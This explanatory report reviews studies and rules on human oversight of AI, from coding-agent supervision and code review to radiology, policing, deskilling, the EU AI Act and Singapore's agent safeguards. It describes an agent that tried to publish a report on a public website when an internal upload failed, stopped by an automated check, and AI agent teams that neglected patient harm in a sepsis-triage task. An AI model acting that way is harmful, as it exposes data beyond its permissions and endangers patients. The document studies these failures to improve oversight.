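Many users already leave the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions were about things like which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

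In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each set off around ten actions. Approving every action would have meant about forty decisions.

The data also suggest that people direct an agent better when they know the task well. The AI model rated each user's expertise in the task itself, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to follow. Of the sessions it rated as novice, 15% ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, against 28–33% of those rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

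If this is right, an organisation should give the job of approving plans to people who know the work, even if they can't program. But Anthropic measured expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made a user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how people's supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one prompt and the next.)

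Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of vigilance. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is reasonable, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

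In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent dataset of coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5–5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished its turn. Correcting an agent mostly after it has acted suits code, which the user can usually change back, but would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends payments.

The two sources differ on whether the agent asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. An organisation that relies on the agent to ask when it is unsure should check its own records to see how often the agent does so.

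Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. This conclusion is convenient for a company that sells agents, but the tester experiment and the habit of switching prompts off both support it. But it depends on people being able to see when something is going wrong. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review. A lawyer may need to repeat much of an agent's research to find out whether the agent missed a case.

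### Reviewing finished work when there is twice as much of it

If people stop approving individual actions, more depends on the review at the end. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to that review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

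The study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase had causes other than AI. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attributed a rise in output of about 46% to AI. There was little sign that developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change became larger.

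Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of changes, starting from 100 in early 2025.

| How people reviewed the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
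|---|---|---|
| With at least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number that people approved without comment nearly tripled. People also commented on more changes than before, so careful review had not collapsed. An approval without comment may follow a close reading or only a click, and the record doesn't show which.

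The obvious measures of quality did not get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. As a rough check, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that the code is as good. The reversal rate does not count undiscovered defects or working code that will be hard to change later. The company also had many new projects and unlimited spending on AI tools, so other organisations may get less output from the same policy.

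Review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations and found that, throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A small number of very productive people may therefore account for most of the gap. If so, limiting how much one person can merge without review might work better than a rule for everyone.

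Another response is to require a more senior reviewer. The Straits Times column mentioned such a rule at Amazon, but the company denies that it exists. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the dispute. In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that a senior vice president had announced a requirement for senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that these engineers do not need senior sign-off, and said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

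Amazon does seem to have planned extra checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an internal note, obtained by CNBC, that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes these measures as temporary and says they cover roughly 335 systems. Checks based on a system's importance are easier to defend than checks based on whether AI helped, because a mistake on the payment page does the same damage whoever made it. They also avoid arguments about what counts as AI-assisted.

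Senior sign-off would take time from the engineers who have the least to spare, and it might not address the cause of the failures. Amazon says that none of them involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have spotted the mistake, but so might the first engineer if a rule on interpreting AI outputs had required checking the source and its date.

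### When nobody in a team of agents is responsible

Reviewing each part separately can miss a fault in the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, a project-manager agent divided the work of building a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared the team's compromise with that of a single agent running on the same model.

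With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was largest for the most capable model. But that model had the smallest gap in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, so using a more capable model does not reliably close the gap.

The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data and, if they saw the harm, less likely to try to fix it. Adjusting for these differences reduced the estimated gap from an average of 24 percentage points across the models to 4. Agents in teams behaved the same way in the news task, but this explained less of the gap.

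Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of organising the team:

- Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average.
- Having the project manager publish a safety specification before dividing up the work raised it by 15 points.
- Doing both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable choice across models and tasks.
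- A group chat helped with some models but not others.
- Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems.

The specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It made agents more cautious within their own parts of the program but did not lead them to test the complete program more often. That would explain why the two worked best together.

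All the agents ran on Claude models, and the researchers designed the tasks so that safety conflicted with another goal. They also defined success as a return to what a single agent would do, which may not be the best compromise for a hospital. Still, the failure of mutual review is a warning for any organisation that replaces human reviewers with AI ones, as the company that He and colleagues describe largely did. Eighty-four percent of its changes got an automated review, but that figure does not show whether any human or AI was checking the product as a whole.

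### Does moving people to plans and exceptions cost them their judgement?

There is a strong case for no longer having people approve single commands. People catch few of the dangerous commands, their performance seems to get worse with practice, and an automated check does much better. Requiring their approval also raises a question of fairness. The Straits Times column describes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they could hardly control. Someone who has to approve two hundred commands a day is in roughly that position.

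The case for relying on plans is weaker. Users reject plans more often, but no study has shown that they reject the right ones. A company could test this by planting serious flaws in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands, and counting how many of the flaws users find. Plans also can't cover everything. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. Even a user who had read every word of the original plan could have approved it. The automated check stopped the agent from publishing the report, which is why organisations need to handle exceptions as well as approve plans.

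One concern about showing people only plans and exceptions is that they will gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge them. This matters little for permission prompts, because people learn nothing by clicking "approve" without reading. It is more serious for the review of finished work. He and colleagues point out that code review spreads knowledge between colleagues as well as catching defects. At their company, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so individuals were still getting practice, but a growing part of the code had never been read by a human. Someone who has to approve a plan to change that code may have only the agent's description of the code to rely on.

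This also affects what an organisation's staff learn. A reviewer's comment can change how the author and the rest of the team work, but when an AI reviewer corrects an AI author, nobody's habits may change. The company may still get good code, but it will depend more on its tools and suppliers to understand why the code is good.

Airlines deal with a similar problem by encouraging pilots to fly by hand sometimes. A software company could choose one change in twenty at random and have an engineer review it line by line, even if the automated reviewer had found nothing wrong. At the company He and colleagues studied, that would have been about two changes a month for each developer. These reviews would give engineers some practice and show the company what its automated reviewers were missing.

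## Workplace studies of interpretation and lasting skill

The records of coding agents could not show whether someone who approved a change had read it. A researcher who sits beside people at work can often tell, and can ask them why they agreed. Over months, this close observation, called ethnography, can also show how habits form and spread through a team. Ethnography usually covers few organisations and seldom measures whether decisions were right, so it is better at explaining how people use an AI than at showing whether they should use it that way.

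### Three radiology departments with one rule

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork at a large American teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. The researchers observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists were training junior doctors and often explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers could gather information that logs do not contain.

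Three departments used AI, one to look for lung cancer, one to look for breast cancer, and one to estimate children's "bone age", a measure of skeletal maturity that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. Under the rule in all three departments, radiologists first reached their own judgement, then looked at the AI's result, then decided what to report. In most of the cases the researchers saw, the AI and the radiologist disagreed about something.

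| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist examines | A CT scan with many slices and adjustable views | Several images of each breast, sometimes with ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand |
| Hardest part of the job | Finding every nodule (a small growth) | Judging whether an abnormality is malignant | Nothing especially hard |
| What the AI shows | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around areas it classes as malignant | An age in years and months, classed as normal or abnormal |
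| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigate, and often change the judgement | Look briefly and dismiss the AI's result | Look at the same x-ray again and keep the first judgement |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on each area the AI had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the area with older scans. One had finished reading a scan when the AI marked three places he had not noted. He examined all three, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When a technical fault kept the AI's results from loading, another radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, worked on a different case while she waited, and went through the scan several more times before reluctantly reporting without the AI's results.

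The breast radiologists opened the AI's results just as regularly, but they usually glanced at the marked area and moved on. One called this "blowing it off". Radiologists in the bone-age department wanted to know why the AI disagreed with them but had no good way to find out. One judged a boy's bone age to be between eight and nine, and the AI put it close to ten. She rechecked the x-ray and the textbook, found nothing new and kept her own answer.

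Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung radiologists' methods "AI interrogation practices", meaning ways of relating the AI's claim to one's own. They argue that a human in the loop adds very little without these practices, because people either accept or ignore the AI's result without much thought.

An override log would not capture most of this difference, because the entry would be the same whether the radiologist investigated a mark for a minute or dismissed it in a second. A usage report would be even more misleading, because it would show the radiologists in all three departments opening the AI's results.

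### Why only the lung radiologists questioned the AI

Attitudes to AI, seniority and the requirement to judge first do not explain the difference between the departments. Attitudes were similar and generally positive in all three, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in much the same way. The requirement to judge first applied to everyone. In experiments, it made people hold on to their first answers, which fits what happened with breast cancer and bone age, but the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds under the same rule.

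Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors: how far the AI could reduce the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time the radiologist had, and how much other evidence was available for checking. Radiologists reading lung scans worried most about overlooking a nodule. The lung tool helped by circling areas on the scan, which they could then examine closely in the CT images. Breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality was malignant, and a shape without a probability or a reason did little to settle that. They also read more than 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes each. The bone-age radiologists had been fairly sure of their answers before they saw the AI's. They were also used to reporting in whole years, so a result such as "6 years 4 months" was hard to compare with anything they knew.

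Three departments are too few to separate these factors. The breast tool may also have been less useful in practice. The radiologists complained that it marked normal scarring and harmless calcium deposits that had not changed for years. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, so if a tool frequently marks extra areas, nearly all of those marks must be false alarms. With only three minutes, the radiologists could have been sensible to ignore most of them.

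The researchers had no data on long-term patient outcomes, so they could not say which department made better use of its AI. One breast radiologist had called a woman back because of a spot that the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. The AI may have been right, in which case taking it seriously would have spared the woman a visit. The lung radiologists may also have accepted some of the AI's mistakes. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that people who regularly adopt an AI's conclusions may come to reproduce its errors.

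The tools studied are also old by now. Knowable Magazine reports that current AI matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. Ignoring a correct result does more harm when the tool is better, but a better tool doesn't give a busy radiologist more time to investigate. The Swedish screening programme dealt with this partly by changing the delegation rule so that the AI's score determined which scans got a second reader. A hospital whose radiologists have three minutes per case may gain more from a similar change than from asking them to think harder about every mark.

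Explanations might help where other evidence is scarce. The radiologists were trying to guess which parts of the x-ray had influenced the bone-age software's estimate. The software could have produced a map showing this, but the hospital had not installed that feature. The head of AI research there thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. In published tests, the bone-age software had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases, but this had not been enough to make people in the department use its results.

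The lung radiologists' way of working was also slower. Radiologists in all three departments spent extra time on the AI's results, even in simple cases. A doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague for a second opinion, but these tools gave one on every case, even when the radiologist had no doubt. If managers buy such a tool to save time and then shorten the time allowed per case, they may leave people too little time to question it.

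### People who interpret the AI for others

In the hospital, the person who interpreted the AI's result also made the decision. Elsewhere, an intermediary explains the output to the people who act on it, which can give the intermediary a good deal of power.

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, followed the Dutch police for 31 months as they introduced an algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers presented its predictions to police managers. At first they acted as messengers and passed the predictions on. They then became interpreters, adding explanations so that the predictions made sense to managers. Eventually they became curators and substituted their own judgement for the algorithm's predictions.

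The officers gained this influence because neither they nor the managers could see how the algorithm reached its results. The managers needed an explanation before they could use a prediction, but they could not check the one they received. The officers' job was to interpret the AI, but they had in effect gained the right to override it. If the police had logged only what the managers received and what they did with it, the record could have shown managers following the algorithm when they were following the officers.

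The officers may have learned which predictions were useless and stopped passing them on, or they may have replaced good predictions with familiar beliefs about crime. Researchers cannot tell which by watching them work. The police could test this by keeping each original prediction with the version that managers received and later comparing both with recorded crime. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because police patrols affect where crime happens and where officers record it.

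Experts can also gain influence while developers are still building the system. In *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) studied over two years how developers built a hiring algorithm for a large international organisation. The developers originally wanted to exclude hiring experts so that the system would learn what made a good candidate from data alone. That was difficult to sustain because the system also had to be relevant to the people who did the hiring. Van den Broek and colleagues describe the developers going back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, which led to a way of hiring that relied on both the experts and the model.

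The two groups learned from each other because working on the system made them think about how they knew what they knew. An expert who has to explain to a developer why a candidate is promising may discover that the reason is weak. This qualifies the theoretical argument that handing decisions to a model narrows what an organisation learns, because building a model can make people examine their own judgement, even if using it later gives them fewer reasons to do so.

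*Hiring algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2024), a later chapter based on a field study of an AI hiring tool, reports that the human-resources staff saw the tool as a chance to raise their standing in the organisation rather than as a threat to their expertise. That may have made them keener to work with the tool, but it also gave them a reason to describe it favourably. Neither publication shows that the organisation hired better people as a result.

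Data scientists often work between AI models and the managers who use them. Joshi and Chakraborty's *AI in the Garbage Cans* draws on 600 hours of observation and informal interviews at three large banks, along with 67 formal interviews, between 2018 and 2020. The bank managers tended to start with a business problem and look for a solution, while the data scientists tended to start with patterns in the data and look for a problem the patterns could solve. A model might therefore predict accurately without being much use to the manager who received it. Joshi and Chakraborty point out that ethnographies often find experts rejecting AI recommendations despite being keen to try the technology. A mismatch like the one at the banks could lead experts to reject recommendations even if they don't distrust algorithms.

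### From an AI warning to a rule in the software

A lesson that only one interpreter knows is easily lost. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* describes how the customer-service team at the pump manufacturer found a way to turn some of its interpretations into shared rules.

The team monitors pumps at customers' sites through sensors. Its older software warns when a reading crosses a set threshold, so it can catch only faults somebody has anticipated. A machine-learning system looks for anything unusual in the data, including problems nobody has seen before, but many of the anomalies it finds are harmless.

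The chapter describes how findings are passed on only in general terms, so the following example is invented. A pump begins to use slightly more power while moving the same amount of water. Neither reading crosses a threshold, but the AI flags the combination.

1. A data analyst works out which readings caused the AI to flag the pump.
2. A service technician considers what could produce that pattern, such as a worn bearing. If necessary, the team asks the engineers who develop the pumps.
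3. Together they decide whether it is a real problem or only a rare but normal event.
4. If it is real, they contact the customer and arrange to protect the pump.
5. They write a new rule, for example to issue a warning whenever power use rises by a certain amount while flow stays constant.
6. The older software applies that rule to later readings, and can show which rule caused each warning.

After the last step, a technician who has never heard of the first pump can act on the lesson, and the rule would still apply if the company replaced the AI model that led to it. Data analysts meet the software developers every week, which gives the team a regular way to get its changes made.

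The team values writing rules for faults that the AI can already detect, because people can read a rule, understand its warnings and change its threshold if it turns out to be wrong. But a rule includes only what the team understood. If the AI was responding to a combination of eight readings and the team wrote a rule about two, the software may miss some faults and raise false alarms. Outdated rules will also build up in the software unless somebody removes them.

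The lessons spread less easily to the rest of the company. Anything meant for other departments had to meet the documentation standards of a formal reporting system. The designers of the next pump would benefit from knowing that a bearing wears out early, but a technician may not think a half-understood pattern is worth a formal report. The software rule doesn't solve this problem, because it specifies when the service team should act, not what a designer should change. The chapter recommends adding easier ways to share such findings but does not report testing them.

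The same publication describes a less advanced project at a German car manufacturer, in a division with about 1,500 staff that makes chassis parts. The project's system for predicting breakdowns produced many false warnings, and a plant operator had to inspect the equipment after each one. To cope, operators made their own rule for interpreting the warnings, which was to collect them and decide which were urgent. The rule was sensible, but it could have delayed the response to a real fault.

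People at the plant disagreed about who should be allowed to adjust the system. Managers worried that staff would change the thresholds to give themselves less maintenance work, so they considered restricting adjustments to a few "key users". Operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines to know which warnings mattered. Another option was to let operators make trial changes, then have a team check them against past cases before making them permanent. This would use the operators' knowledge while guarding against self-interest. The evidence comes from company documents and four in-depth interviews during the project, which describe the disagreement but don't establish which side was right.

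Staff can also store a judgement about an AI in its settings. Ruissalo, in *Transition to Human-AI Work*, interviewed staff 66 times over two years at a Finnish accounting company where an AI system suggests which account each invoice belongs to. The system lists its less confident suggestions for an accountant to check. Accountants can also switch the system on or off for each client, or for individual suppliers to that client. If the AI keeps misclassifying one supplier's invoices, an accountant can switch it off for that supplier within seconds, turning a bad experience into a delegation rule. Unlike the pump team's rules, the setting doesn't record the reason for the decision. A colleague who finds the system switched off a year later can't tell whether the AI still makes the mistake, and may leave it off long after a better model has arrived.

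### What happens when the AI is taken away

Even when an organisation has excellent rules for reading an AI's output, its staff may be unable to do the work without the AI. Experienced staff may have lost the skill, or newcomers may never have developed it.

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, tested the effect on newcomers in an online experiment that took about half an hour. It was not a workplace study, but it isolates something that is hard to observe at work. The 291 participants in Britain repeatedly chose between a safe investment and a risky one that paid more if the market was high and nothing if it was low.

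Before each choice, participants received opinions from four experts. In a good economy, one expert was right 80% of the time and another 50%. In a bad economy, their accuracy rates were reversed. Participants did not know this pattern, but they saw the result of every choice and could gradually work out whom to trust. For the first half of the experiment, 149 participants also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. These predictions then stopped without warning. The other 142 participants never saw the model's predictions. The table shows how often each group made the more profitable choice.

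| Group | First half | Second half | Whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 60.2% | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| AI in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% | 66.8% |

People who had used the AI did worse after losing it than people who had practised without it. While they had the AI, they followed it increasingly often but did not get better at noticing when it was wrong. Their results improved during the first half, but this seems to have happened because they relied more on the AI, not because they understood the experts better.

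The harm was fairly small and faded with time. The gap between the groups was almost five percentage points immediately after the AI was removed and had nearly closed by the end. Over the whole experiment, the people who had used the AI still did better, gaining 11.5 points while they had it and losing 3.2 afterwards. Even if the loss had been permanent, they would have come out behind only after making over three and a half times as many decisions without the AI as with it. An employer might accept that trade-off for ordinary investments, but not for a rare emergency in which one bad decision does lasting damage.

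The difference in the second half is also less certain than the reported significance test (p < 0.01) suggests, because the test appears to treat each person's thirty choices as independent, although choices by the same person tend to be similar.

About 12% of the people with the AI happened to see it make a mistake on their first choice. They overruled it more often afterwards, and once it was gone they did about as well as people who had never had it. Bauer and colleagues conclude that making people aware of an AI's errors can protect their learning. This would be an easy remedy, and it is plausible, but the result comes from only about 18 people. The test is worth repeating with a larger group who are shown an early mistake by design.

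Workplace studies of older software differ on whether automation erodes existing skills. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2018 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of an IT services company whose software had automated the accounting for its fixed assets, such as equipment. The accountants' loss of skill became apparent only when they no longer had the software. Other studies found no such loss. In one from Egypt, employees using new business software recognised that it depended on their knowledge to work properly. These systems did not learn from data, so the findings are only a rough guide to the effects of current AI.

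*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After that, whether a doctor had the AI depended on the date of the examination. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

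Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true fall could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 10.5 points. The result is more worrying because the doctors were very experienced rather than beginners.

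It is still unclear whether using the AI caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres that had never introduced it, so some other change between the two periods, such as in patients or workload, could have contributed. Experts are also unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. A more likely explanation is that doctors got used to the AI highlighting growths and searched less carefully on days without it. Researchers could test this by showing the same doctors recorded examinations in which the growths are in plain view. If the doctors recognised them as well as before, the problem would be how they searched, which is probably easier to correct than lost knowledge.

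Bauer and colleagues point out that such losses matter even if an AI is almost always available, because model drift can leave people to decide by themselves until there is enough new data to retrain the model. They would then need their own skill just when the work had become unfamiliar. This matters less if the AI performs well in new conditions, but people also need skill to judge whether it does.

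### Lessons in people, rules and software

These studies help test the claim that organisations learn mainly through their routines. All three radiology departments had the same written rule, so the knowledge of how to question the AI was evidently not in the rule. It was not in the AI either, because American regulations at the time barred approved medical tools from learning in use. The lung radiologists' discoveries could improve the tool only if the supplier released a new version.

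The remaining explanations are individual skill and shared habit. The differences were greater between departments than between senior and junior staff, which suggests habit. Preti similarly found that acceptance of dosing advice varied more between dialysis clinics than between doctors. One senior lung radiologist had come from a hospital without such a tool and now considered it "mission-critical". This could be because the department passes its habits on to newcomers, or because the tool was useful and any competent radiologist would have discovered how to check it. The departments did different work with different evidence, so their habits could have developed without anyone teaching them.

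The pump team offers a clearer case, because its lessons became software rules. If the technicians all left, the rules would still produce warnings. But their replacements might struggle to write the next rule, since the team's ability to interpret a strange reading depended on analysts and technicians who understood one another's work. An organisation can store what it has learned in software, but its ability to learn still depends on its people and how they work together. A company that counted only the rules might think it could safely disband the team.

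This supports a narrower version of the claim about routines. A routine for interpreting AI can produce shared knowledge, but it can also produce only a shared way of dealing with the output. Much of the learning happened in the regular meeting of analysts and technicians, though many of the lessons ended up in the software. At the Dutch police, regular interpretation changed who had influence, but it is uncertain whether anyone learned to predict crime better.

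In the investment experiment, good results during the first half left people with less skill of their own, but a manager who looked only at performance with the AI would have seen steady improvement. None of the workplace studies measured performance with and without the AI over several years, which would be the best way to find out how much skill people were gaining or losing.

The arrangement at the Polish centres shows how an organisation could collect that evidence. A hospital could have doctors work without the AI on a few randomly chosen days each month, and track results with and without it over several years. If results without the AI fell in every department, staff would probably be losing skill. If they fell in only some, the hospital could send someone to observe what the other departments were doing differently. Patients seen on days without the AI would lose any benefit from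 it, so the hospital should limit the number of these days, or use recorded cases where these are realistic enough.

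## Written rules and surveys of practice

The three radiology departments worked quite differently under the same written rule, so written rules are weak evidence of what people do. They are better evidence of what regulators and managers expect human oversight to achieve, and they often determine which records an organisation keeps. Surveys cover far more organisations than fieldwork, but they usually rely on one manager's account of a whole company.

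### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, sets the requirements for designing "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit assessment and policing. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

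- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. It can otherwise organise the work as it likes.

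The Act therefore guarantees that someone can override the AI, but neither article requires the deployer to find out whether the overrides were right. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The loans at the Chinese lender ran for about two years, so six months would be too short to learn much from them. An automatic log may also omit the person's reasons for an override. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, so the gap may be smaller in banking than in, say, recruitment.

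The Act is much more specific about remote biometric systems that identify people, for example by matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. If each person catches half the wrong matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter of the wrong matches get past both. But if each also rejects 5% of the correct matches, the pair will reject nearly 10%. The second check adds much less when both people find the same faces confusing.

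Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to The National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit assessment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay gives a European committee time to publish technical standards, and the law will presume that a company that follows them complies. Whether anyone has to measure a reviewer's catch rate could depend more on those standards than on the articles themselves.

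### Singapore's rules for banks and their agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, emphasises the institution more than the individual reviewer. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* describes guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, that apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI. They are supervisory expectations, which institutions can meet in ways that suit the scale and risk of their AI use. Institutions should meet the first group of expectations by October 2027 and the rest a year later.

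The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that each institution should keep an inventory of its AI systems, listing each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. Such an inventory amounts to a written delegation rule. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, but credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stronger controls.

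An institution also remains accountable for AI that it buys from a supplier. If the supplier changed a default setting, as Anthropic did with permission prompts, a bank would still be accountable for what the agent did under the new setting, even if the bank had never chosen it.

Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) says that the November 2025 draft guidelines would require institutions to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue when designing human oversight, and to document interventions. That goes further than the EU's requirement to help people "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness does little for a reviewer on their two-hundredth case of the day, but a daily limit on cases might help.

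For AI agents, MAS has published a more detailed proposal called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which places a check between an agent's decision to act and the action. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists SAFR's four parts: a record of the agent's identity and permissions, a store of the rules that apply to it, an engine that compares each proposed action with those rules, and an audit log. MAS developed SAFR with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa.

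Suppose a bank lets an agent pay invoices of up to $5,000 from existing suppliers. The agent proposes to pay $3,000 to one of them, and the engine lets the payment through. The agent then proposes to pay $3,000 to a new supplier. The engine can pause that payment until a person has looked at it, and the log records both decisions. In other cases the engine may let an action go ahead but flag it for later review.

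This design fits the evidence that automated checks catch far more of the dangerous commands than people do when clicking through prompts. But a permission check can pass an action that is wrong. If a fraudster sends a false $3,000 invoice in the old supplier's name, the agent has the authority to pay it, and only a rule about verifying invoices would stop the payment.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

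### How banks count overrides of credit scores

Lenders have had written rules for overriding credit scores since long before the AI Act, and these rules are much more precise about what to record. The lender sets a cut-off score, above which it normally approves applicants. American bank examiners call it a low-side override when an officer approves someone below the cut-off, and a high-side override when an officer denies someone above it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for examining credit card lenders distinguishes three grounds:

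- An informational override rests on a fact that the score leaves out, such as a new job.
- A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications, for example from existing customers.
- An intuitional override rests on the officer's own judgement.

The three kinds of override call for different responses. If officers keep citing the same missing fact, the lender can test whether adding it would improve the model. Policy overrides don't reflect an officer's skill, so a manager comparing officers should leave them out. Intuitional overrides carry the greatest risk of unequal treatment, because two similar applicants may get different answers with no reason recorded in either file.

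The lender also has to count overrides consistently. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 700 score above the cut-off and 300 below. Officers deny 70 of the first group and approve 15 of the second. The high-side rate is 70 out of 700, or 10%, and the low-side rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%. A lender that divided the 15 by all 1,000 applicants would report a low-side rate of 1.5% for the same behaviour. A single combined rate of 8.5% would be worse, because it would not show that most of the overrides were denials of applicants above the cut-off.

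The last step is to compare results. If the 15 low-side loans perform as well as loans just above the cut-off, the officers may have known something useful, although 15 loans are far too few to be sure. The lender has no repayment records for the 70 high-side denials, but it can sometimes buy credit-bureau data on how those applicants repaid other lenders, which fills part of the gap.

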